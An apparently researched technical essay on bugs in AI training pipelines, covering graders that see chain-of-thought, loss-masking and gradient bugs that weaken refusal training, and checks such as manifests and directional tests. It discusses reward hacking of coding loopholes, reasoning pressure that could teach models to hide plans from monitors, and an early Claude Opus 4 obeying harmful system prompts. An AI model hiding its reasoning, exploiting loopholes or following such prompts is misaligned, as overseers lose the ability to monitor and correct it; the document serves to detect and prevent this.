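If an engineer joins a scoring instruction, some reasoning and an answer, the result has the label and `for_grader` blocks its release. Python programmers often build instructions with formatted strings, which turn every object into plain text. Without the `__str__` method, a formatted string would silently drop the label. Like the units in F#, the label is lost when the text leaves the program as plain text.

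Labels on text do not catch every way the reasoning can influence the grade. A function could search the reasoning for the word "cheat" and return 0 if it finds it. That 0 would carry no label, even though it depends entirely on the reasoning. To catch this, a library would also have to label numbers, true-or-false values, and every decision a program bases on them. Strict tracking would label the answer too, because the model's reasoning shapes it. The library has to exempt the answer deliberately, since training is meant to let the reasoning affect the grade through the answer.

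Label tracking takes much more work than a transcript type and makes ordinary string handling awkward. It seems worthwhile mainly for large teams where many people write graders and pass transcripts around.

### Swapping the reasoning and comparing rewards

A perturbation test needs no new types and treats the reward code as a sealed box. Redwood Research suggests taking random episodes, changing the reasoning while leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the reward changes:

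```python
def reward_changes(reward, prompt, reasoning, substitute, end_marker, answer):
    original = reward(prompt, reasoning + end_marker + answer)
    swapped = reward(prompt, substitute + end_marker + answer)
    return original != swapped
```

The test has to start from the raw completion, because if it changed the reasoning after other code had split the text, it would miss bugs in the splitting.

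The test should also use several kinds of substitute reasoning. Reasoning from another completion of the same prompt is realistic, and an empty passage reveals graders that require reasoning to be present. Neither would expose the grader in Redwood's example, which reacts only to a stated wish for power. To catch that kind of grader, a tester has to insert such a statement, or an admission of cheating, and see whether the score drops. In TRL's boxed-answer example, substitute reasoning with a wrong boxed answer would reveal the fault on the first try.

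With a deterministic grader, a single change in reward proves a leak. A grading model may give different scores to the same text, so the tester also has to grade unchanged completions twice and compare the two rates of disagreement. Suppose verdicts on unchanged text differ 3% of the time and a leak raises this to 4%. The tester needs about 5,300 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the leak raises the rate only to 3.1%, the tester needs roughly 460,000 of each. A tester can also measure how far scores move instead of counting changed verdicts. Redwood Research proposes taking the average difference between scores given with and without access to the reasoning, then dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward. This would estimate how much of the reward comes from the reasoning.

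Inspecting the grader's input takes far less effort than the swap. A tester can put a random string of letters into the reasoning and search for it in everything that reaches a grader. One match shows a leak, even if the reasoning doesn't affect the grade. This check misses indirect leaks, such as a token count or another model's summary of the reasoning, so the swap is still needed.

### How many samples an audit needs

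A person can also simply read what the graders received. If a share p of all episodes is faulty, the chance that n random samples include at least one faulty episode is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Faulty share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as in Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5%, as in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error | 1% | about 30,000 |

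Redwood Research argues on this basis that reading 100 random samples would probably have exposed Anthropic's larger error. This assumes the reader knows that the grader should not see the model's reasoning. Someone who checks only whether the scores look sensible could read all 100 samples and miss the error.

Reading 30,000 transcripts to find the rarer kind of error is impractical, but better sampling can reduce the number. Anthropic's larger error affected particular task areas, so one sample from each training environment would work better than 100 from the whole mixture. It would find any environment that always exposes the reasoning, even one that is rarely used. Redwood also suggests focusing some of the audit on influential stages, such as the end of training. If the 0.01% of episodes that are affected all fell within the last 1% of a run, they would make up 1% of the episodes in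 that part, and 100 samples from it would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

Before the first run with a new set of environments, there may be no representative episodes to sample. A library can instead run the search for a planted string on every environment before training starts, and block the run if a grader receives that string.

### Rewards that need the reasoning

Some rewards are meant to depend on the reasoning. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards* describes a function for picture-based mathematics problems that takes the model's complete response and calculates 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format. The format score checks for a tag and a boxed answer, so a correct answer in the wrong format earns 0.9 at most. Developers may also reward a model for keeping its reasoning short, or for reasoning in the user's language so that people can read it.

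A library that enforced non-interference without exceptions would make these rewards impossible, and users would soon switch the protection off. The library could instead offer a few reviewed functions that read the reasoning and return only a narrow fact about it, such as whether there is exactly one reasoning block or what share of its words are English. The user's reward function would receive only that fact. This follows the pattern of Google's SafeHtml. A reward based on the share of English words still puts pressure on the reasoning, but it creates little incentive to conceal a plan that the model can describe in English.

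### Pressure that does not come through the grader

The guards described so far all act on the reasoning field, but models do not always keep their reasoning there. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between the thinking and output fields, and sometimes think in the output. A grader that reads only the output, as designed, then grades that thinking too. He guesses that this does more than the accidents to explain why, in his view, Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

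Training on answers can also change the reasoning, an effect called spillover. The same model writes both, so if a grader penalises a subject in the answer, the model may start to avoid it in the reasoning too. Redwood Research reports that researchers have observed this, and considers it quite possible that spillover does more harm than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It therefore warns companies and activists against concentrating too much on accidental grading.

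A KL penalty may have a similar effect, because it normally applies to every token, including the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained models in a programming environment with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them both with and without a KL penalty, but its reasoning matched what it did only in the run without one. A possible explanation is that the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so each sentence that admits to it increases the penalty. Two runs are too few to settle this, but they show that a designer who wants readable reasoning has to consider the whole objective as well as the grader's input.

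As models improve, their reasoning may become harder to monitor in any case. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and that better pretraining helps models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Developers may not notice this control for some time. Cheng observes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when the model was released.

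Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, but it can also pass reasoning habits from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also selected some of these transcripts using filters that had access to the reasoning. A filter that discards examples because of their reasoning favours clean-looking reasoning, much as a grader would. Non-interference should therefore apply to such filters too, so that changing only the reasoning never changes whether an example stays in the training data.

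## Defaults in fine-tuning libraries: which text is trained on, and how much it counts

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns a safety objective from example conversations. The library's settings determine which tokens in each example the model is trained to write and how much each token counts.

In a hypothetical training example meant to teach a model to refuse, a user asks how to make a toxic gas at home, and the assistant replies that it can't help with that. The request takes 30 tokens, including the markers around it, and the refusal takes 10, including the token that ends it.

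### One refusal on its way to the optimiser

The trainer first turns the conversation into a single string. Hugging Face's TRL does this with the chat template that comes with the model unless the user supplies another one, and training runs with either.

The loss mask determines which of the 40 tokens count. According to *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation page for this part of TRL, the default depends on the dataset's format. If the dataset has separate prompt and completion columns, only the 10 tokens of the refusal count. If it stores the same conversation as a list of messages, all 40 count, so three quarters of the counted tokens train the model to write questions about toxic gas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this wastes training and can make a model memorise prompts.

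Counting every token is sometimes right, such as when an engineer wants a model to learn the language of medical records. But people who are alert to such details also use the default. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) list common mistakes in training code. For their own supervised fine-tuning, they counted every token, including the prompt, and noted that this was TRL's default.

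A user whose data is a list of messages can set `assistant_only_loss=True` to train only on the assistant's replies. The setting is off by default. It needs marks in the chat template that show where each assistant reply begins and ends, and Hugging Face notes that most templates lack them. TRL adds the marks for well-known model families, but users of other models have to check whether their template has them. The setting counts every assistant reply. To count only the last one, the user can put the rest of the conversation in the prompt column. A contributor to the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* prefers this arrangement because the boundary is visible in the data. The contributor also recommends looking at the text that counts toward the loss, since a run can finish normally even when the wrong tokens are counted.

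By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example, which can remove the refusal altogether. The 40-token example fits, but some people try to get around refusals by putting a long story before the dangerous request. If the story takes 1,200 tokens, the trainer discards the refusal that follows it. The model then learns to write the beginning of the attack if all tokens count, or learns nothing from the example if only the completion counts. This default therefore does the most damage to examples that teach a model to resist long, manipulative prompts.

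The trainer also pads short examples so that all the examples in a batch are the same length, and it masks the padding tokens, which leaves them out of the loss. If a model has no padding token, TRL uses the end token instead. As Matrenok and colleagues describe, an earlier version then masked every end token, including the real one after the refusal, so the model never learned to stop. It would write "I can't help with that" and carry on, perhaps with an invented next question or the answer it had just declined to give. The log would not show the problem, because TRL calculates both the loss and the token accuracy only over unmasked tokens.

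Older documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library warned users to make sure that the padding and end tokens differed. The maintainers have since fixed the code, but it still falls back to the end token for padding. This is safe as long as the trainer identifies padding by its position and not by its token.

Two further faults on the list concern the end token. Some models learn one end token in their first training and another in fine-tuning, while their configuration file still contains the old one. The program that runs the model then stops only at the old token, which the model no longer produces, so the replies don't end. According to TRL's current documentation, users of certain Qwen models should set the token by hand for this reason. The other fault was in TRL's code for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward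 model. The code added an end token even when the chat template had already added one. Matrenok and colleagues reported in 2025 that this bug was still present. It probably has little visible effect, since generation stops at the first end token, but the extra token is still included in the probability that DPO calculates for each reply.

### How much a short refusal counts

When a batch is too large for memory, engineers split it into micro-batches. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four micro-batches of 8 examples should have the same effect as one batch of 32.

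Until October 2024, the widely used Transformers library, on which TRL builds, averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. For example, one micro-batch might hold a 10-token refusal and another a 1,000-token answer to a harmless question, counting only the tokens in the replies.

| Method | Weight of each refusal token | Weight of each token in the long answer | Refusal's share of the total |
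|---|---|---|---|
| Average each micro-batch, then average the two | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/2,000 = 0.0005 | 50% |
| Average over all 1,010 tokens | 1/1,010 ≈ 0.001 | 1/1,010 ≈ 0.001 | 1% |

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirms that the second method is correct. The error made each token of the refusal count about 50 times as much as it should have. If both examples had been in the same micro-batch, the refusal's share would have been 1% even with the faulty code. So an engineer could have changed how strongly the model learned to refuse by moving to a processor with more memory and using larger micro-batches.

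The error gave short refusals extra weight, so fixing it may have weakened some safety training. If a team had chosen its number of refusals by testing models trained with the faulty code, the same data would have provided less refusal training after the upgrade. This is a deduction from the arithmetic, since the published tests of the error measured losses and parameters, not refusals.

According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), one researcher noticed the problem in 2021 and another rediscovered it three years later. Unsloth reproduced it by training with a total batch size of 16, split in different ways. The more the batch was split, the higher the loss was and the further the final parameters were from those of the unsplit run. Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss whatever its length. Without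 that assumption, the faulty loss can be lower. If the refusal's tokens average a loss of 0.5 and the long answer's average 1, the faulty method gives 0.75 and the correct one gives 0.995. An engineer therefore could not have relied on a suspiciously high loss to find the bug.

The error came from an interface that gave the loss function inside each model one micro-batch at a time, without the number of tokens in the others. Within a day, Hugging Face shipped a change that let the function accept the total count. Its engineers called the old behaviour "mostly a default that should be updated by the end-user". But users would first have had to work out that there was an error, and almost nobody did for three years. TRL now also passes the total count to user-written loss functions.

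Such repairs do not always last. Matrenok and colleagues list several later bugs in the same calculation, including one that made the reported gradient grow with the number of micro-batches. They found the most bugs in libraries that try to serve the most users and purposes, and ask maintainers to put more effort into testing.

Even when the loss is correctly averaged over tokens, the result can surprise an engineer who thinks in terms of examples. If 5% of the examples are 10-token refusals and the rest are 1,000-token answers, the refusals get only about 0.05% of the weight. That may be enough, because models seem to relearn refusals from very few examples, but they also lose refusals quickly.

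### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on general question-and-answer datasets that contained nothing harmful, yet the models gave more harmful responses afterwards. Lyu and colleagues found the same in 2024 after training a Llama 2 model on school mathematics.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) later measured how little training this takes. They fine-tuned two models on harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, then gave them harmful requests. They compared LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, with training all parameters. The table shows the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

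| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all parameters | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training all of Llama's parameters damaged its general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, when guessing gives 25%. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times TRL's default and went through the data five times instead of TRL's three, so a run with lower settings might do less harm. But general damage can't fully explain the rise in unsafe answers, because Qwen lost less than five points on MMLU after 100 examples while its unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64%.

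LoRA's protection wears off with more data, which fits an earlier result. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used LoRA with nearly 15,000 examples and found more harmful answers in every combination of model and dataset. They repeated each run with five random seeds, and in the most extreme case, changing only the seed moved the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 73% to 82%. The paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without that training, which leaves some doubt about how much safety training they had to lose.

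The damage is easy to repair. After the run with 100 harmless examples, 10 refusal examples brought unsafe answers down to 0%, and after the run with 5,000, 50 were enough. Just starting the model's reply with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model. Guo and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, which turns this recognition into a refusal. Their tests of general ability don't measure whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests.

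A library could therefore mix a few dozen refusals into every dataset by default, but this would be wrong for some users. A company that trains a model to classify threatening messages needs the model to process them, and companies draw the line between dangerous and merely sensitive questions in different places. It is more reasonable for the library to prompt the user for a set of refusals and record when the user declines.

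The chat template also affects how much fine-tuning damages safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on harmless instructions, either in the model's chat template or as plain text without its markers. They tested every model in the chat template, as a real user would use it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

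| Model | Test | Before | Trained on plain text | Trained in the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 28.7% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

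In five of the six comparisons, the model trained in its chat template was less safe than the one trained on plain text. Engineers normally treat a mismatch between the formats used in training and deployment as a bug, but here it protected the model's refusals. The models trained on plain text also improved much less at following instructions, which was the purpose of the training. This is probably because training in one format changes behaviour less in another. If so, the same mismatch would do harm when the new examples are themselves refusals, because they would have less effect in the format that users see.

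Budathoki and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the probabilities of a larger teacher. With Gemma, harmful requests succeeded 51% of the time on SORRY-Bench when both models used the chat template, but only 18% when the student alone used it and 17% when the teacher alone did. These results suggest that the damage depends on both models using the template, although the researchers consider the student's template the main cause.

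### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

A training run can process every example correctly and still be missing important ones. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that early versions of the model had obeyed many plainly harmful system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, an early version searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test, early versions almost always complied with a system prompt to help sell sham medical products through a health app.

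While looking into this, Anthropic found that it had left out "sysprompt_harmful", the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts, even though the team had prepared it in advance. Sam Bowman, who works on alignment at the company, wrote that a colleague noticed the omission and mentioned it in a chat message. Bowman attributed the omission at least partly to a typo in a configuration file.

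Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem. But according to the system card, Anthropic did not think the omission was the only cause, and needed several different changes to its fine-tuning. The final model very rarely followed such prompts.

The omission also affected an outside evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it even internally. Anthropic believes that the model's obedience to harmful system prompts largely explains Apollo's findings. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and relied on similar scenarios of its own.

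The training code as it stood could not have produced an error message. A list of datasets with one missing is still a valid list, and the loss still decreases on the remaining data.

### A manifest that stops the run

The trainer needs a second list to compare with the first. A data manifest names the datasets that a run must contain and the smallest acceptable number of examples from each. In this sketch, every example carries the name of its source:

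```python
from collections import Counter

def check_manifest(required, examples):
    counts = Counter(e["source"] for e in examples
                     if e["tokens_in_loss"] > 0)
    missing = {name: f"{counts[name]} of {least}"
               for name, least in required.items()
               if counts[name] < least}
    unlisted = set(counts) - set(required)
    if missing or unlisted:
        raise ValueError(f"missing: {missing}; unlisted: {unlisted}")
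```

If the manifest requires 5,000 examples from `sysprompt_harmful` and the configuration leaves that dataset out, the run stops before its first step with the error "0 of 5000". A misspelt source name would appear twice, once as a missing dataset and once as an unlisted one.

The function should run on the examples that the trainer will use, after all filtering, sampling and truncation. A dataset can appear in the configuration with a sampling weight so low that its examples are hardly used in training. If only completions count toward the loss, the condition on `tokens_in_loss` also excludes refusals that the length limit has removed.

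Somebody has to write the manifest separately from the configuration, ideally when the team writes down the safety objective. A script that generates it from the configuration would copy the omission, so the two lists would agree. Typos in the manifest stop the run, so somebody will find them.

A manifest of names and numbers does not describe what the data contain. Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an Anthropic experiment about a fictional misaligned AI. The transcripts lacked the system prompts that explained the fiction, and early versions of the model sometimes treated details of the story as fact. Nobody would have listed these transcripts in a manifest, because they came in with other text. Anthropic's remedy is to add canary strings to such files, which are fixed sequences of characters that let developers recognise and exclude them.

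A manifest saved with the model would also help a company describe its training correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. The corrected card says the training data also drew on the public test set. The reported scores were not affected because they came from a separate set of questions.

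### Settings that should have no default

The library can supply a suitable default for most of the settings in this table. Only the developers can decide the last two, and a wrong choice for either produces no error.

| Setting | What the library should do |
|---|---|
| End token | Include it exactly once and count it in the loss |
| Padding | Ignore it by position, whichever token it uses |
| Split batches | Give the same gradient as one large batch |
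| Chat template | Use the model's own, and save it with the trained model |
| Examples over the length limit | Stop if cutting would remove part of a reply that counts |
| Weight of short replies | Count tokens equally, and print each dataset's share of the weight |
| Which messages count | Require a choice |
| Which datasets must be present | Require a manifest when a run combines several datasets |

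Whether libraries should make engineers choose how to weight short replies is a close call. Some teams will want each example to count equally, but counting each token equally is a familiar convention, and another compulsory setting would annoy users. A log line such as "refusals: 5% of examples, 0.05% of weight" would show the effect to engineers who care about it.

TRL should require engineers to specify which messages a model is trained on. It could replace its two true-or-false options with one required setting, `train_on`, that accepts "all text", "every assistant reply" or "last reply". A colleague could then read the choice in the script without knowing how the library treats each data format. The change would break existing scripts, as Gym's switch to five return values did. Hugging Face could break fewer of them by requiring the setting only for lists of messages, because a dataset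 with separate prompt and completion columns already shows where the training text begins.

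## Tests and monitors that check meaning during training

An engineer can make every required choice correctly and still train on the wrong objective, because a fault may be in the library's code or appear only when training runs on many processors. A better interface does not help with such faults. Catching them requires checking what the code does against what it should do, before or during the run.

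### Known good and bad outputs

A directional test is the cheapest check of this kind. An engineer collects pairs of outputs whose ranking nobody would dispute, such as a plain refusal and a harmful answer to the same dangerous request, and confirms that the training code prefers the right one:

```python
def check_direction(reward_path, trainer, pairs):
    for prompt, good, bad in pairs:
        r_good, r_bad = reward_path(prompt, [good, bad])
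        if not r_good > r_bad:
            raise ValueError(f"good output: {r_good}, bad output: {r_bad}")

        trial = trainer.copy()
        before = trial.log_prob(prompt, good) - trial.log_prob(prompt, bad)
        trial.update(prompt, [good, bad])
        after = trial.log_prob(prompt, good) - trial.log_prob(prompt, bad)
        if not after > before:
            raise ValueError("the update favoured the bad output")
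```

Here `reward_path` covers everything between the raw completion and the final reward, including parsing, weights and clipping. The comparison also fails on a tie. In the earlier example, clipping made destroying records no worse than interrupting somebody's work, so a pair with one of each would have stopped the run. A pair of completions 20 and 220 characters long would have exposed the missing minus sign in Hugging Face's quick start.

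The second half makes one small update to a copy of the model and checks that the good output has become more probable relative to the bad one. This catches a sign error introduced after the reward is computed, as may have happened in OpenAI's GPT-2 run. The two outputs should be about equally long, since GRPO gives the tokens of short answers more weight. The update does not test the KL penalty, which has no effect while the policy and the reference model are identical. To test the penalty, an engineer can start from a policy that already differs from the reference model, give every output the same reward, and check that the divergence falls.

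A learned reward model will get some pairs wrong even when it works, so the test needs a threshold. Suppose a sound model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and a reversed one ranks 25% correctly. With 20 pairs, the sound model gets more than half right 98.6% of the time, and the reversed one 0.4% of the time. Twenty pairs are therefore enough to detect a reversal, but not a subtle flaw.

The pairs cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a grader that ranks them all correctly may still be easy to exploit. An engineer who has misread a "safety" column could also write the pairs backwards, but this mistake is less likely with two written answers than with a column of numbers. Graders often run on other computers and can change during a run, so it makes sense to repeat the reward half of the test every few hundred steps. The perturbation test for reasoning leaks, in which the reward must stay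 the same, can use the same examples.

Another quick check that many engineers rely on is to train on a single batch and see whether the loss collapses. A reversed reward passes this check because the optimiser can reduce the wrong loss just as easily. The check also misses most ordinary bugs. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) inserted 17 kinds of silent bug, such as an unused layer or an optimiser that omits some parameters, into 191 models. The torchtest2 library runs up to 18 checks on one batch and had not been tuned on any of these models.

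| Method | Inserted bugs caught | Healthy models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Monitoring 100 training steps | 48% | 13% |
| The older torchtest library | 40% | 24% |
| Training on a single batch | 22% | 0% |
| Running one step without a crash | 0% | 0% |

A typical torchtest2 check takes about a second. But none of the 17 bugs is a reversed reward, and tests of this kind often cannot find real bugs. Gwardys examined 28 reproduced bugs from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and 18 real training errors from another study. Only three in each group were silent bugs that a test of the model before training could find.

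The library found one real bug in GCViT, an image model in the popular timm collection. The code mixed information between images, so the model's output for one image depended on which others were in the batch. In a reward model, a similar bug would make a reply's score depend on the other replies in the batch. A directional test should therefore run each pair in a batch of normal size.

### Small tasks with known answers

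A directional test checks one reward or one update, but some faults show only in what an agent has learned by the end of training. *DERAIL*, a 2020 task suite, tests for such faults with problems so small that the best behaviour is obvious. Each task isolates one possible weakness, much as a unit test checks one function. The researchers ran every method on each task with 15 random seeds and 500,000 steps per run.

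Two of the tasks test how a program handles the end of an episode. The agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or leave early. In one task it gains 1 point per step, so it should stay, and in the other it loses 1 point per step, so it should leave. The researchers tested three implementations of the imitation method GAIL. Those from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. The third, by the researcher Justin Fu, had the opposite bias. Testing on only one of the two tasks would have made at least one biased implementation look perfect.

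The same tasks exposed a flaw in a program that learns from preferences. It compared fragments of equal length and ignored that some led to an early ending. Since every step was worth the same, all the fragments tied, so the program learned nothing from the comparisons and kept its random initial reward. As a result, some runs matched the expert by luck, while others did no better than chance.

A third task tests for a flaw in the theory behind some methods. The agent can take a safe route to a reward of 1 or a shortcut that leads half the time to a reward of −100. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes the expert can choose lucky outcomes, and it performed poorly, as the researchers expected. A later version that accounts for chance did well.

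*DERAIL* also helped the researchers improve the preference-learning program. In one task, the agent must make ten correct choices between two options before it gets any reward, so random choices succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. The program often failed, probably because it only collects comparisons of behavior the agent already shows. If the learned reward for a good state is too low, the agent avoids that state and the program never gets the comparisons that would correct the error. Making 10% of the agent's actions random gave the most stable results across the suite. A bonus for unfamiliar states helped on this task but gave poor results on two others.

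These tasks predate the current training of language models, but the idea carries over easily. The earlier example of a model that refuses a dangerous request 10% of the time can serve as a diagnostic task. The engineer replaces the language model with a single adjustable probability, gives refusals a reward of 1, sets β to 1, and trains until the refusal rate settles. With small steps and large groups of completions, the result identifies the formula that the trainer uses:

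| What the trainer does | Final refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward minus the KL penalty, as intended | 23% |
| Reverses the reward | 4% |
| Puts the K3 estimator in the loss | 32% |
| Does the same and divides by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO | 59% |
| Omits the penalty, or puts K1 in the loss | Close to 100% |

This test takes seconds on a laptop, and a library's maintainers could run it after every code change. They would need to record 59% as the expected answer for standard GRPO, so the test would also document how far that method departs from the objective in most papers. The test does not cover what the toy model leaves out, such as chat templates, long replies and splitting work among processors.

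### Two implementations side by side

Engineers can find faults in the parts that a toy task leaves out by training the same model with two implementations and comparing the numbers. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) used this method to find a serious bug in DeepSpeed, a large-model training library that several other libraries use.

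DeepSpeed can save memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) by offloading, which keeps the optimiser's data in the computer's main memory. When an engineer splits a batch into micro-batches, the GPU adds up their gradients and DeepSpeed should copy the total to main memory. The faulty code copied only the first micro-batch's gradients, so with eight micro-batches the optimiser ignored seven eighths of the examples. A directional test would have passed if its pair was in the first micro-batch.

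The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and was still in version 0.18.9 when Limozin and colleagues found it. It affected TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory whenever users combined offloading with either of two common memory-saving modes. DeepSpeed's maintainers have since accepted a fix that moves one line of code.

The researchers also found that OpenRLHF still had a loss-averaging error that gives tokens in short replies too much weight. Hugging Face had fixed the same error in Transformers in October 2024. To separate the effects of the two bugs, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version of the code and averaged its scores on six tests, five of them in mathematics.

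| Code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, which does not use DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The optimiser bug was visible in the training curves all along, because it made the gradient much smaller than normal and shifted the average loss. But an engineer with a single run cannot tell how large the gradient should be, and the model still improved.

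These bugs led several research groups to a wrong conclusion about how to combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. Recent papers proposed mixing the two and reported better results. Their own methods ran in verl, which did not have the DeepSpeed bug, but several of the papers took their fine-tuning baselines from affected libraries, so the comparison unfairly favored the mixed methods.

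With the bugs fixed, the usual sequence scored 57.0 on mathematics with the Qwen model, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of five mixed methods. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method, although three of the five published Llama results used a different chat template. The bugs do not explain every case. SRFT's baseline was weak because its learning rate was ten times lower than in the other papers. SRFT also still scores higher than the usual sequence on tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 against 59.9. For two other methods, there is too little published detail to confirm that the bugs affected their baselines.

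The fault would also have affected safety training, though this study reports no safety scores. If a team fine-tuned a model on 400 refusals with eight micro-batches per batch, only about 50 refusals would have influenced the model in each pass through the data. The team might then have concluded that refusal training works poorly.

Comparing two implementations can reveal a fault only if they don't share the faulty part. Results from TRL and OpenRLHF would have matched, because both relied on DeepSpeed. Limozin and colleagues checked their fix against verl and against OpenRLHF with offloading switched off. Switching off one option takes much less work than comparing against a separate implementation, and maintainers can automate it. They can compute the gradient for one fixed batch with and without offloading, or with the batch whole and split, and require the results to match apart from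 rounding errors. Since users can combine dozens of options, maintainers have to choose which combinations to test.

Engineers can also find a missing step by comparing two implementations of the same calculation. TRL can calculate its GRPO loss itself or use Liger Kernel, a set of faster GPU routines from LinkedIn. Users noticed that gradients were about 100 times larger with Liger Kernel when a separate program, vLLM, generated the replies. yukiu00 (2026), in *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss*, traced most of the difference to a correction that TRL applied and Liger Kernel silently ignored.

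When no trustworthy second implementation exists, a person can compare the code with a published formula. A contributor found the TRL bug that Bajaj describes by comparing the code with the specification of the DeepSeek-V3 model. The bug affected importance-sampling ratios, which correct for differences between the model that generated a reply and the one in training. The KL penalty needs a separate ratio for each token, but with the setting `importance_sampling_level="sequence"`, TRL used the average ratio of the whole reply.

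Suppose a reply has two tokens with ratios of 2 and 0.5 and KL estimates of 0.4 and 0.1. The correct penalty is (2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1)/2 = 0.425. The bug applies the average ratio of 1.25 to both tokens, which gives 0.3125. In this example, it weakens the penalty on the token where the model has drifted further. The number of runs affected is unknown.

Checking code against a formula takes an expert's time, and the formula can also be wrong, like the published reward-model loss that lacked a minus sign. Agreement between libraries can mislead too. If the developers of another library had used TRL as their reference, they would have copied its error to make their numbers match.

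### Rules inferred from healthy runs

Some faults appear only in large training runs that are too expensive to repeat. In 2022, Hugging Face trained the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Several GPUs held copies of some small layers, which were meant to stay identical, but a DeepSpeed bug limited the size of the gradients on only one GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after ten days, while investigating another one. They needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

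*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool for catching such errors as they happen. It learns rules, called invariants, from programs known to work, then checks whether a new run satisfies them.

TrainCheck runs a few example programs, such as official tutorials, and records their function calls and the state of the model and optimiser. It then tests candidate rules of five kinds. One kind requires two values to be equal, and another requires one event to happen during a second, such as a change to the model's parameters during every optimiser step. For each candidate, TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule held from those where it failed, and discards the rule if it finds none.

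In a small version of the BLOOM training, the rule "weights on different GPUs are equal" failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers are deliberately split so that each GPU holds a different part. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck, using a run on only two GPUs, found that the rule held whenever a certain setting marked the layer as not split, and kept it with that condition. When the researchers reproduced the BLOOM bug, TrainCheck reported it in the third training step, one step after the faulty code first ran.

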